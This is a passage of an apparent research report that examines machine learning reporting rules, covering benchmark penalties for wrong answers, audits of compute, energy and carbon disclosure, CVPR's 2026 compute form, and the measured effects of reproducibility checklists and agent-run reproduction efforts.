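|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Under ordinary scoring, the guessing model wins by 70 points to 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guessing model falls to −20 while the other keeps its 60. A developer who wants first place then has to teach the model when to abstain.

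A separate hallucination test would be easier to introduce, but Kalai and colleagues think it would achieve little. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, though its grading scale might still favor a decent answer containing a falsehood. A developer who trained a model to abstain would gain on the new test but lose on those nine. Changing how the main benchmarks are scored would remove that loss, and some school exams already deduct points for wrong answers.

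The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model should do to maximize its score. Kalai and colleagues don't test whether developers would change what they do if benchmarks adopted the rule. Under that rule, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything scores zero and, oddly, outranks the bold model above, even though the bold model answers at least 60 questions correctly. The method also requires correct answers that anyone can check the model against, and many safety questions, such as how much a model would help a skilled attacker, don't have them.

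### What supporters of disclosure can reply

Supporters of disclosure can reply that some information has to be reported routinely before anyone can rank by it. Benchmark maintainers can count wrong answers themselves, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used, how many runs failed before the final one, or which safeguards didn't work. This reply is strong for the resources used in training and weaker for behavior that outsiders can test.

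A combined score also hides value judgments in its weights. Suppose model X scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for safety, while model Y scores 80 for both. Y wins by 80 to 75 if the two count equally, but X wins by 84 to 80 if accuracy makes up 80% of the total. X wins whenever accuracy's share is above two thirds, and no experiment can show whether it should be. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) raises the wider question of whose values AI research encodes. Reporting the scores separately at least lets readers see the trade-off and disagree with it.

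People who want to change the score can answer that ranking by accuracy alone is also a choice of weights, with 100% on accuracy and nothing on the rest. Kalai and colleagues admit that their thresholds may be "somewhat arbitrary" and that penalties matched to real harm would be impractical, because harm depends on who uses the answer and for what. But they would state the threshold in the instructions, and a model with well-calibrated confidence could score best at every threshold. That avoids much of the dispute over weights for hallucination, but it doesn't help in deciding how much accuracy to give up for a lower risk of misuse.

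### Where the views part

Both camps expect authors to fill in compulsory forms, but they disagree about whether the answers will ever be useful. Superficial answers could reflect indifference or inexperience. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92% of respondents said that examples of impact statements would have helped them most, which suggests that inexperience was part of the problem. If so, answers should improve over the years even if the consequences for authors stay the same. If authors are indifferent, answers should stay superficial or get worse as people find wording to copy.

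Advocates of reporting and skeptics disagree more sharply about whether giving an honest, complete answer changes what researchers try to achieve. Advocates expect comparison and embarrassment to change researchers' aims. Skeptics expect researchers to describe the same projects in more detail, and to change their aims only once acceptance or rank depends on the quantity they report.

A vague safety figure in an appendix may do little good, but readers can allow for its flaws. Once that figure affects rank, developers have a reason to exploit those flaws. People who want safety to count toward the score therefore have to show that at least some safety properties can be measured well enough to compete on, while supporters of disclosure can start with rough numbers.

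Finally, the two camps would rely on different people for enforcement. A conference needs thousands of busy reviewers to read the answers and judge them consistently. The maintainers of a few benchmarks could change a scoring rule themselves and refuse to list any model without the required data. But they could not stop a developer from abandoning their benchmarks and advertising results on another test.

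## Do authors report compute and energy when asked?

In recent audits, about half of machine learning papers gave some details of the computation behind their results. Far fewer reported energy use, and even fewer estimated emissions, partly because the main conferences ask authors about computation but not about electricity.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS covers compute in a single checklist item, which *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) reprints with the item's guidelines. Authors state whether they provide, for each experiment, "sufficient information on the computer resources" needed to repeat it ("type of compute workers, memory, time of execution"). Under the guidelines, authors should say whether they used an internal cluster or a cloud provider, give the compute for each run and estimate the total. They should also disclose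 whether the whole project "required more compute than the experiments reported in the paper", for example because early experiments failed.

The guideline on whole-project compute addresses the problem Strubell's team raised in 2019, but authors can satisfy it without giving a number. Strubell's team could have reported the 120 GPU-hours for one run and added only that the whole project took more. Some authors do give the total. According to the completed checklist in *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, an appendix gives the project's total compute and average training times.

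ACL Rolling Review asks whether authors reported the number of parameters in their models (the values a model learns in training), the total computational budget (for instance, in GPU-hours), and the computing infrastructure. This request for a total is more direct, but authors still have to decide whether to include failed runs.

Neither conference form has a question on energy or emissions. NAACL's checklist came closest, by accepting an estimate of energy use in place of a runtime. The campaign for energy reporting has so far led conferences to add questions about compute. In 2026, Chiu was still asking conferences to add an optional field for carbon emissions, which suggests that the major ones did not already require it.

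### What the audits counted

The earliest audit comes from Henderson and colleagues, who drew a random sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019 and looked for several kinds of information:

| Information in the paper | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Hardware used | 46 |
| Runtime, in any form | 45 |
| Computational complexity, such as operations, compute time or number of parameters | 17 |
| Energy | 1 |
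| Carbon emissions | 0 |

These figures show that authors commonly reported hardware and runtime before the campaign for energy reporting, which began in 2019, could have had much effect. They don't predate all reporting rules, though, because NeurIPS made its reproducibility checklist compulsory that same year.

Chiu compares this audit with 1,000 papers from ICML 2025. By Chiu's count, the share with "compute metadata" rose from 17% to 57.3%, the share with energy data from 1% to 9.0%, and the share with carbon data from zero to 5.9%.

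The first of these increases is probably much too large. The 17% matches only the complexity row in the 2019 audit, and "compute metadata" seems to be a broader category that would include hardware. If it does, the 2019 share was at least 46%, the share of papers that named their hardware, and may have been higher if some papers gave a runtime without naming hardware. The increase would then be at most 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten points because the first sample was so small, so authors may have become only slightly more likely to describe their computing in those six years. The two samples also come from different conferences, so even a real difference may not be a change over time.

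The increases in energy and carbon reporting are smaller but more believable. If none of 100 sampled papers gives a carbon figure, the true share could still be as high as 3%, but it is unlikely to be 5.9%. Energy reporting also seems to have grown by more than chance would explain. This somewhat supports voluntary norms, since authors were apparently doing more than the forms required. However, some of the growth may come from papers about efficient methods, whose authors measure energy because it is their main result. More of these papers would raise the average even if other authors' habits stayed the same.

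The chart in Chiu's slides shows that 1.4% of papers report compute, energy and carbon together, but the text gives 1.8%. The headline then uses 1.8% for carbon reporting alone, which is 5.9% in the chart. Reporting all three is rare by either figure, at fewer than 20 papers in 1,000. If the chart's 5.9% is right, at least 41 papers in 1,000 published an emissions figure without giving both compute and energy, so readers couldn't fully check that figure or recalculate it for another location.

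### More hardware details, but not GPU-hours

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering 13,921 computational linguistics papers published at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025. The researchers labeled 400 papers by hand, tested a language model against those labels, and then ran it on the full set. On a score that counts both missed and false findings, where 1 is perfect, the language model got 0.93 for finding GPU names and 0.88 for getting both the GPU model and the number of GPUs right. Errors of that size could shift the shares by a few percentage points but could not produce the trend.

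About 30% of papers named an identifiable GPU model in 2020, and 57% did in 2025. Over the same period, the share of all papers that also stated the number of GPUs used rose from about 15% to 49%. Reports also became more complete, since the share of GPU-naming papers that left out the number fell from about half to roughly one in seven.

This is the best evidence that authors have started reporting more about compute, but it doesn't show that a checklist caused the change. All three conferences belong to the same association, so there is no comparable group of papers outside its rules. GPUs also became more central to the field during those years, and authors may have started mentioning them as a normal part of describing an experiment.

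The 57% probably understates how many authors reported a GPU when they had one to report. Some papers have none to report because they are theoretical or analyze existing data. In others, the authors query a commercial language model over the internet and never learn what hardware it runs on. Chen and colleagues found that the type of institution barely predicted whether a paper reported its GPUs, once they allowed for year, conference and topic. Company secrecy and a lack of GPUs at poorer universities are therefore not the main reasons for missing reports.

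Readers can't tell how much computation a project used from even a complete description of its hardware, since the same eight GPUs could have run for an hour or a month. Chen and colleagues multiply the number of GPUs by their theoretical top speed, which measures the equipment's capacity, and leave out GPU-hours and energy. Their audit therefore shows authors getting better at reporting hardware, which is the easiest part to report and doesn't require a log of their runs.

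### What happens when software fills in the field

Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models, has guidelines for reporting training emissions on a model's documentation page but doesn't require developers to do so. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) collected data on all 170,464 models on the site in March 2023. Only 1,417 of them, or 0.8%, had an emissions figure, and the proportion had stopped growing.

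AutoTrain, a Hugging Face tool that records emissions automatically, produced most of these figures, having been used to train about 1,293 of the models. Developers entered a figure themselves for between 120 and 150 models, fewer than one in a thousand. Castaño and colleagues reviewed this group by hand, filling in missing details and removing models with suspicious figures, no documentation or too many near-copies of the same basic model. About 50 remained.

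The comparison supports Henderson's suspicion that tedium keeps authors from reporting energy. The figure appeared when software did the work, but hardly ever when developers had to do it themselves. Hugging Face is an imperfect guide to how conference authors would behave, though, because many of its models are small experiments with no paper, and an author trying to get past reviewers has more reason to fill in a form.

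Automatic reporting also loses much of the effect that campaigners hoped reporting would have on researchers. Many of the AutoTrain models had no documentation apart from the emissions figure, and Castaño's team suspected that the models were of low quality. Their developers may never have looked at the figure. That doesn't matter to a funder who wants data on the whole field, but software that adds the figure unnoticed will do little to startle researchers with their own totals and make them plan differently.

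### From GPU-hours to carbon

A reader who knows the GPU-hours can estimate the emissions by multiplying three quantities:

emissions = energy × overhead × grid intensity

Energy here means the electricity that the processors use, and an overhead of 1.1 means that the data center needs 10% more on top. For grid intensity, Henderson and colleagues give typical values of 0.024 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for hydropower and 0.82 for coal. Here is an invented job of 1,000 GPU-hours in two regions, one supplied entirely by hydropower and the other entirely by coal:

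| | Hydropower region | Coal region |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 1,000 GPU-hours | 1,000 GPU-hours |
| Power per GPU | 0.3 kW | 0.3 kW |
| Energy used by the GPUs | 300 kWh | 300 kWh |
| Energy with overhead of 1.1 | 330 kWh | 330 kWh |
| Grid intensity | 0.024 kg/kWh | 0.82 kg/kWh |
| Emissions | 7.9 kg | 271 kg |

The coal region's figure is 34 times as high. Real grids mix several sources, but the gap between two grids can be nearly as wide, as in Chiu's figures for Quebec and Australia.

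The other two quantities are also uncertain, but less so. Authors who haven't measured their power use usually multiply the hours by the chip's rated maximum power, as if it had run at full capacity. Some estimates use a third of capacity instead. If power use fell in proportion, the job in the table would need about 110 kilowatt-hours instead of 330. At full capacity, with the 58% overhead that Strubell's team assumed, it would need 474. An outsider's energy estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of about four, and a carbon estimate without the location by a factor of 34. The measuring tools that Chiu recommends are accurate to within 20–30%.

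Location is also the easiest of these facts to report, because an author who rents computing usually chooses the region from a menu. NeurIPS asks whether authors used a cloud provider, but large providers have data centers on many grids. Adding a line for the region would probably improve outsiders' carbon estimates more than any other change to the form. The checklist was designed for reproducibility, and it may omit the region because that adds no information about the research itself.

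### The CVPR compute form

CVPR's 2026 compute form was more ambitious, and the conference set up a committee to analyze the answers. CVPR's *Organizers* page lists six committee chairs, including Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Emma Strubell and Roy Schwartz, whose papers started the campaign for energy reporting. With campaigners among the chairs, CVPR was probably the major conference most likely to include energy on its form.

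Yet the full CVPR (2026) form has no field for energy, carbon or where the computing was done. It has five sections, and only the first and last are compulsory. In the first, authors give the type and number of their processors, the memory and storage, and the kind of infrastructure, such as a shared university cluster or a cloud provider. In the last, they confirm that the information is accurate. CVPR estimated that these two sections would take about five minutes to complete.

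Authors first report GPU-hours in the optional second section, where they compare their method with the strongest existing one and give the computation needed to reproduce the result. They can count operations instead. The third section, also optional, covers the whole project. Authors can break down their total by hyperparameter search, failed experiments and debugging, and several other categories, and give the project's start and end dates. CVPR asked for this information in more detail than NeurIPS does. In the fourth section, authors can agree to submit anonymized logs from Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs.

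Authors could comply with even the compulsory part without naming any GPUs. Three weeks before the deadline, the CVPR organizers clarified that authors who could not or would not share data should submit the form with an explanation. They accepted lack of time, company secrecy and competitive concerns as reasons.

One form, submitted with a paper at a workshop attached to the CVPR conference, shows how little an author could provide. It lists one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory on a shared cluster, and gives the cluster's total memory and storage type as unknown. The fields for performance, computing time and development are empty. The author still ticked the boxes confirming that the information was accurate and that the paper was eligible for an efficiency award. The form was valid under the rules, but it doesn't show how most authors responded.

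Besides hiding the answers from reviewers, CVPR promised to publish only anonymized results and said it would delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. These protections ruled out two of the ways campaigners expect disclosure to change research. Readers couldn't compare figures from individual papers, and authors had little to be embarrassed about if only a committee knew what they used. The forms could still supply data for policy, gradually change habits to some extent, and lead to awards.

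The awards were the only part of the scheme that rewarded efficiency. Authors who completed the first three sections and the last could receive an "Efficient CVPR" badge or, for the best results, a "Compute Gold Star". Those who also submitted good logs could be named "Compute Transparency Champion". Winners got a prominent place at the conference and on its website.

To compare papers, the form has authors divide their computing time by the percentage improvement over the strongest existing method. In the form's example, 1,000 hours produce an improvement of 58.55%, or about 17 hours per percentage point. But the result depends on how an author expresses performance. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 90% to 91% after 1,000 hours. That is a 1.1% improvement in accuracy, or 900 hours per point. The error rate falls from 10% to 9%, which is a 10% improvement, or 100 hours per point. The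 same method therefore appears nine times as efficient if the author reports errors instead of accuracy. Choosing a weak method for comparison would also improve the score. The committee could correct for some of this, since it compared papers within the same kind of task and could use other criteria, but a fair efficiency score is hard to define even when computing time is easy to count.

### What CVPR learned about GPUs and acceptance

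CVPR said in advance that it might look for correlations between authors' computing resources and their reviews. A strong link could support the case for government programs that give researchers access to computing, or for more work on efficient methods. *CVPR 2026 Recap* (mlhonk, 2026), a newsletter post by someone who attended the June conference, reports that the main finding was that acceptance "correlated strongly with a higher GPU count."

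The attendee's explanation is that people with more GPUs can run more experiments, so they are more likely to find something that works. That is plausible, but well-equipped groups also tend to have experienced authors, larger teams and better data. Reviewers never saw the form, so it can't have influenced them, though many authors mention their hardware in the paper. Whatever the cause, the correlation suggests that researchers who want a paper accepted have little reason to use fewer GPUs, so an efficiency badge would have to provide one.

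Computing power seems to matter less after acceptance. In the computational linguistics papers, Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in reported GPU capability went with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in citation ranking among papers on the same topic from the same year. About 14.5% of the best-equipped fifth of papers were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest. This is consistent with the CVPR finding because Chen's team studied only published papers, so any advantage GPUs give in getting published had already taken effect. They also cite a 2025 study by Hao and colleagues that linked GPU resources to both publication outcomes and citations in research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt.

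The June presentation also gave averages of four GPUs per researcher and 40 gigabytes of memory per project, according to Machine Heart's *ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026* (2026). Like the compulsory section of the form, these numbers describe equipment rather than how much it was used, and a few very large clusters could raise the average well above what a typical author has.

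CVPR announced the release of its compute report on October 28, 2026. CVPR's *Technical Program* (2026) reports 16,092 submissions, so the form could yield far more data than any earlier audit, even if only a small minority of authors completed the optional sections. The overall response rate is a poor measure of openness because it includes authors who submitted an explanation instead of data. The share who filled in the second section is a better measure of how many authors will report GPU-hours when asked but not required to, since they had nothing to gain from it except a possible award.

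CVPR called the form a pilot, and it looks less secure for 2027 than newer rules do. The 2027 CVPR author guidelines highlight the compulsory statement on language models, but their summaries of new policies and of grounds for desk rejection do not mention a compute form. CVPR could still collect the information another way, but it has not given compute reporting the same prominence or penalty.

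## What reproducibility checklists changed

Reproducibility checklists are among the oldest reporting requirements in machine learning, so researchers have had time to study their effects as well as whether authors fill them in. Papers have become much more open about code, data and methods over the past decade, but most of that improvement began before conferences required checklists, with descriptions of hardware the clearest exception.

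### The NeurIPS program of 2019

NeurIPS combined its first compulsory checklist with a code policy and a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers. Under the policy, NeurIPS expected authors who tested a new algorithm to release code with the final version of an accepted paper, but it didn't enforce this. Authors could release a rewritten program instead of the one behind their results, and the program didn't have to run if it depended on private data or special hardware. The checklist, which authors completed at submission and again with the final version, covered code and items such as error bars, the number of runs and the computing infrastructure. In the challenge, volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, nearly twice as many as in the previous challenge, often as a final project for a university course.

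Code became more common. Pineau and colleagues report that 74.4% of accepted papers had it by the final version, compared with less than half the year before. At submission the share was about 40%, but that figure relied on the authors' own answers. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) report that authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed it for only 27.7%. Almost three in ten claims went unconfirmed. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, and some authors may have meant that they would release the code later, so the gap doesn't measure dishonesty.

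Reviewers made some use of the code and checklist answers. They reported that code was available in 5,298 reviews, looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. Pineau's team asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate the paper, and 34% said yes. Those reviewers also gave higher scores, perhaps because a well-organized paper is easier to match to its checklist. Authors from companies at first submitted code less often than academics, but their papers were accepted at a higher rate, so leaving code out can't have been a serious handicap.

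The 2019 figures can't show how much of the increase in code came from the checklist. Authors faced the checklist and the code policy at the same time, and they knew that strangers might soon test their results. To separate the effects, NeurIPS would have had to pick some authors at random to get the policy without the checklist, much as researchers in biology have randomized a checklist of their own. Other conferences from that period offer a rough substitute:

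| Conference | Policy on code | Checklist | Final papers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Optional | Trial, with the final version only | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and considered in decisions | None | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected with accepted papers | Compulsory | 74.4% |

Two thirds of accepted authors at ICML shared their code under a code policy with no checklist. The share was much lower during the 2018 trial, which used the checklist without a code policy. This suggests the policy mattered more. The evidence is weak, though, because sharing code was becoming normal anyway and the 2018 authors saw the checklist only after finishing their work.

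### Ten thousand checklists from computational linguistics

Magnusson and colleagues analyzed the checklists for 10,405 submissions to four computational linguistics conferences in 2020 and 2021, excluding withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. Authors had to fill in the checklist, but they didn't have to include any of the listed information in the paper. They answered "yes" to 62.7% of the questions.

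Magnusson's team compared the accepted papers with 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, which another group had checked by hand before the checklist existed. Eight of ten items had become more common, including details of hyperparameters and efficiency. Progress then seems to have stopped. Apart from items whose wording or answer options had changed, no item's answers differed by more than 6.6 percentage points between the four conferences. If authors had been forming a habit, the rates should have kept rising, although one year is a short time to see that.

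The comparison with 2018 is flawed because it sets authors' claims against what readers found in the papers. In 2020 and 2021, authors claimed to link to code in 45.9% of submissions. Magnusson estimates that if they overstated this as much as the NeurIPS authors had, the true share was about 33%, so self-reporting alone could add 13 points to an item. A sample of 50 papers can also be off by up to 14 points through chance, so an apparent rise of 20 points on a single item might not be real. But the 2018 sample included only papers with experimental results, which have more to report, so the comparison may also understate the improvement.

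Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. When Magnusson's team grouped submissions by their number of "yes" answers, that number explained about half of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups, though it would be a much weaker predictor of any one paper's chances. The exception was the 664 submissions with "yes" for every item, which had acceptance rates 3.3 to 9.9 points below the average for their conference. Some of these papers probably lacked the information, since ticking every box is a quick way to complete a compulsory form.

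Reviewers seem to have judged the papers rather than the checklist answers, and that dip is the best evidence for this. If they had rewarded the answers themselves, papers that answered "yes" to every question would have done best. The correlation is therefore no reason to think that another "yes" would have gotten a particular paper accepted.

Reviewers rated papers with code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, the largest difference for any checklist item, but accepted them at almost the same rate as papers without it. Some authors collected a new dataset but neither shared it nor described how they had made it, and 28.9% of their papers were still accepted, compared with 39.4% of all submissions. Authors who did describe their new data also had a below-average acceptance rate. A researcher responding to these incentives might reasonably avoid collecting new data,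 which the checklist's designers did not intend.

### Improvement before the checklists

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, avoided the problem of self-reporting by having a language model read the papers. They examined 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024 and recorded which of seven kinds of information those with experiments contained. The share that linked to code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with at least five of the seven kinds rose from 8% to 43%.

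Coakley and colleagues then fitted trend lines before and after each conference introduced a checklist or, at ICLR, guidelines for an optional reproducibility statement. Across seven items and five conferences, growth sped up in only 15 of 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance. The share of NeurIPS papers with code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before 2019 and by 4.9 afterwards. They conclude that the improvement came from a broader movement toward open science, which may also have produced the checklists.

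This test could miss some real effects. Suppose 50% of papers report an item and the share is growing by three points a year. If a new checklist raises the share to 70% at once and growth then continues at three points a year, reporting has improved but the slope of the trend hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened with code at NeurIPS, where the share of final papers with code rose by more than 24 points in a single year, by Pineau's count. Growth also has to slow when nearly all papers already report an item, as with open datasets, which 91% of papers used by 2024. For ICML, which introduced its checklist in 2023, the trend after the checklist is based on two years of data.

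Hardware is the one item for which growth sped up at all five conferences. The table shows the yearly growth in the share of papers that describe it, in percentage points:

| Conference | Rule | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist, 2019 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| ICML | Checklist, 2023 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| ICLR | Optional statement, 2022 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| AAAI | Checklist, 2021 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
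| IJCAI | Checklist, 2021 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

ICLR is a useful comparison because it publishes much the same kind of research as NeurIPS and ICML but has only an optional statement. Its growth in reporting barely changed, while growth increased severalfold at NeurIPS and later at ICML, which based its checklist on the NeurIPS one. This is the best evidence that a checklist has made machine learning authors report something they would otherwise have left out. Some of the increase may come from the checklists themselves, since NeurIPS now publishes completed checklists with the papers and the language model could have counted hardware mentioned in them.

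At IJCAI, which like AAAI covers AI as a whole, hardware reporting grew slowly even though the conference's short checklist emphasizes computing infrastructure. Magnusson and colleagues note that IJCAI didn't collect the answers, which may be why. But AAAI required authors to complete its checklist and also saw little change. Putting a question on a form evidently isn't enough to change reporting, and nobody has shown which feature of the NeurIPS form made the difference.

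### Who checks the answers

Magnusson's team recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable. ACL did so in 2023. The current NeurIPS instructions, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reprints, also require one or two sentences of justification for every answer, even "not applicable". Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it doesn't make every author careful. Jinnath and Zhao found contradictions in the EMNLP 2025 checklists.

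Penalties are mostly for missing answers. ACL Rolling Review's checklist instructions, for instance, set no penalty for citing a section that lacks the information. Organizers are stricter about false statements they can look up. In a 2026 statement on fabricated references, ACL reports that it desk-rejected submissions citing works that don't exist, and that it found more than 100 accepted papers with the same problem during final checks.

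AI tools could help catch unsupported answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which authors could send their paper to GPT-4 before it went to reviewers. GPT-4 compared each checklist answer with the text and suggested improvements. The tool handled 234 submissions. Of the 78 authors who answered a survey afterwards, more than 70% found it useful, and a similar share said they would revise the paper or the checklist. The most common complaint was inaccuracy, followed by excessive strictness. In one example, the tool's output confirmed that a question about proofs didn't apply to a paper but still suggested adding assumptions.

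These authors had volunteered, and most users didn't answer the survey, so the figures probably make the tool look better than it is. In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper a second time, usually with longer justifications, though these weren't necessarily more accurate. When Goldberg's team had an AI model rewrite the justifications, partly with invented claims, without changing the paper, the tool became much more lenient. Comparing one text with another can reveal that an author forgot something, but not whether the experiment took place.

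At STAI-X, a small conference in 2026, organizers published accepted papers only after resolving any problems with reproducibility. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes the process. For each table and figure with experimental results, authors stated which command would reproduce it, how long that would take, how closely the output should match and which parts nobody else could rerun. An AI agent then tried to run the code, with a limit of 30 minutes for each result, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors.

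The agent checked 133 results from 36 papers, and 85 of the checks produced no output. In 68 of those, it judged that the authors didn't need to do anything, for instance because they had already said that the data were private. Three of the 48 checks that did produce output revealed a problem. Reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and mismatches between code and paper. Authors supplied fixes or explanations, and reviewers closed all 20 issues, although in some cases nobody had reproduced the full result.

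This comes closer than any self-reported checklist to showing that a reporting requirement made papers more accurate, because authors corrected specific errors before publication. Dong's team reran the audit on the ten papers that had problems, using either the authors' checklists or blank ones. The agent flagged 58% of results as needing action from authors with the completed checklists and 72% with the blank ones. Some of that difference arises because completed checklists provide useful context that spares authors pointless requests. But authors can also reduce the number of requests by promising less in the checklist, which gives them a new way to avoid scrutiny.

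### Whether published results hold up

A link to code is enough for a "yes" on a checklist, but it doesn't prove that the code produced the reported number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found that developers released code for 83% of the systems but random seeds and execution records for only 38%. Without those records, an outsider often can't trace a result back to a particular run.

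Sharing code seems to make studies much easier to reproduce. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. They succeeded at least partly with six of the seven studies that had shared code and data, and with five of the 15 that had shared only data. They could work with badly documented or incomplete code, but badly described data often stopped them.

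They also found no sign that describing the computing infrastructure mattered for reproduction, though with so few studies they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The checklists had their clearest effect on this item, which is one of the easiest to supply but may be one of the least useful for their stated purpose. A safety checklist will probably produce a similar pattern, with authors readily naming the test they ran but being slower to supply what a reader needs to judge it.

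Coakley and colleagues used Gundersen's success rates to estimate that the reproducible share of papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The estimate assumes that these rates hold at every conference and in every year. The rate for papers with code and data comes from six successes out of seven, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. The estimate also reflects only changes in how many authors share code, not in how well the code works.

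AI agents can now attempt reproductions, which makes more direct tests possible. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when there was no code. The order matches Gundersen's findings, though some failures are surely due to the agent, and authors who release everything may also do more careful work.

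The largest test so far involved ICML 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for the participating coding agents, set the goal of reproducing the main claims of every paper at the conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026) reports that 1,221 participants used agents to test 2,226 papers over 19 days. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. In 23%, at least one claim appeared to be false or was in dispute. These numbers are rough because independent teams disagreed about 242 papers and some supposed refutations turned out to be wrong. Dong and colleagues mention one refutation that organizers withdrew because the agent had compared running times in different units.

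ICML had required a checklist for three years by then, so a checklist clearly doesn't keep out all unreproducible claims. Nobody ran a similar test on older ICML papers, so it is unknown whether there are fewer such claims than before. The closest earlier figure comes from Edward Raff, who in 2019 reported reproducing 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. But Raff worked alone over several years, mostly on a kind of method he knew well, so his success rate is a poor baseline for a 19-day event.

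### How far the effects reached

The checklists demonstrably got authors to answer the questions and, at NeurIPS and ICML, to describe their hardware. They may also have contributed to the jump in code sharing in 2019. Evidence of later effects is much weaker. Self-reported answers were often inaccurate, and the STAI-X audit improved accuracy by running the code, which ordinary conferences don't do. A third of NeurIPS reviewers found the answers useful, but no study has shown that an answer changed a decision.

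There is even less evidence that authors changed their experiments. More of them now describe how they ran an experiment, but none of these studies measured whether they run it differently, for example by repeating it more often to report error bars. Authors also didn't move into theory in any visible numbers, although doing so would have let them avoid much of the paperwork, since most checklist items apply only to experimental work. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of theoretical papers fell from 10% to 6% between 2014 and 2024.

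Nobody designed these checklists to change what people study. ACL Rolling Review introduced its own in 2021 to "inform and educate" authors, and a researcher can satisfy every item on any topic. A safety checklist would more plausibly influence the choice of topic, because some topics are more dangerous than others, but reproducibility checklists provide no precedent for that effect.

The reproducibility challenge, one part of the 2019 program, did lead people to do research they probably wouldn't have done otherwise. Participants submitted reports on their attempts to reproduce papers, conference reviewers assessed 84 of the reports, and the best appeared in a journal. The challenge didn't depend on the checklist, since volunteers had taken on 123 papers in a similar challenge at ICLR in 2018, before the checklist existed. The 2019 challenge offered students course credit and a chance at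 a publication for work that conferences rarely reward.

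## Did compute reporting change what researchers optimized?

Rules on reporting compute have probably changed little about what machine learning researchers try to optimize. AI has become far more efficient since the campaign for energy reporting began in 2019, but its efficiency was already improving, and some of the largest gains came from companies that disclose almost nothing about their computing. Contests that rank entries by speed or cost have a better record, though mostly on narrow tasks.

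If compute reporting had redirected research, then more papers should have aimed at efficiency, the same result should have taken less compute to reach, or researchers should have used less compute in total. Any effect of the NeurIPS checklist should also begin after 2019 and be stronger at NeurIPS than elsewhere.

### More papers about efficiency

Research that calls itself Green AI has clearly grown. *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz, 2023) found 98 studies, the earliest from 2015 and 76% of them from 2020 or later. The yearly count jumped from 7 in 2019 to 20 in 2020, just after the campaign's first papers. But *Green AI: A systematic review and meta-analysis* (Rojahn and Grum) counted 6 articles in 2019 and only 8 in 2020, rising to 24 in 2024. The 2020 jump therefore depends on which papers a review counts.

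The choice of search terms explains some of the growth. Verdecchia and colleagues searched for titles that combined a term for AI with "green" or a variant of "sustainable". That gave them 16 relevant studies, and they found the other 82 by following citations. The name "Green AI" dates from 2019, so earlier researchers who shrank a neural network had no reason to put it in a title. Not all of the studies were attempts to save energy, either. Only 51 of the 98 propose a solution, while 35 report observations and 12 argue a position. The most common topic, with 28 studies, is monitoring the footprint of AI models. The campaign may have encouraged research on measuring energy use more than research on reducing it.

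The whole field was growing too. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that paper counts rose in all five subfields it covers, and rose faster after 2015. Rojahn and Grum's count quadrupled in five years, while submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. If the field grew at the same rate as NeurIPS, Green AI's share of papers rose by about three quarters. That is a real increase, but it is based on a few dozen papers a year.

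*On the Carbon Footprint of Economic Research* (Alonso-Robisco, Esparcia and Jareño, 2026) gives a broader count. It collected 410 preprints and used ChatGPT to remove those that only apply AI to environmental problems, leaving 310. The number of these preprints rose sharply in recent years. Work on making models more efficient to run, rather than to train, was among the fastest-growing strands.

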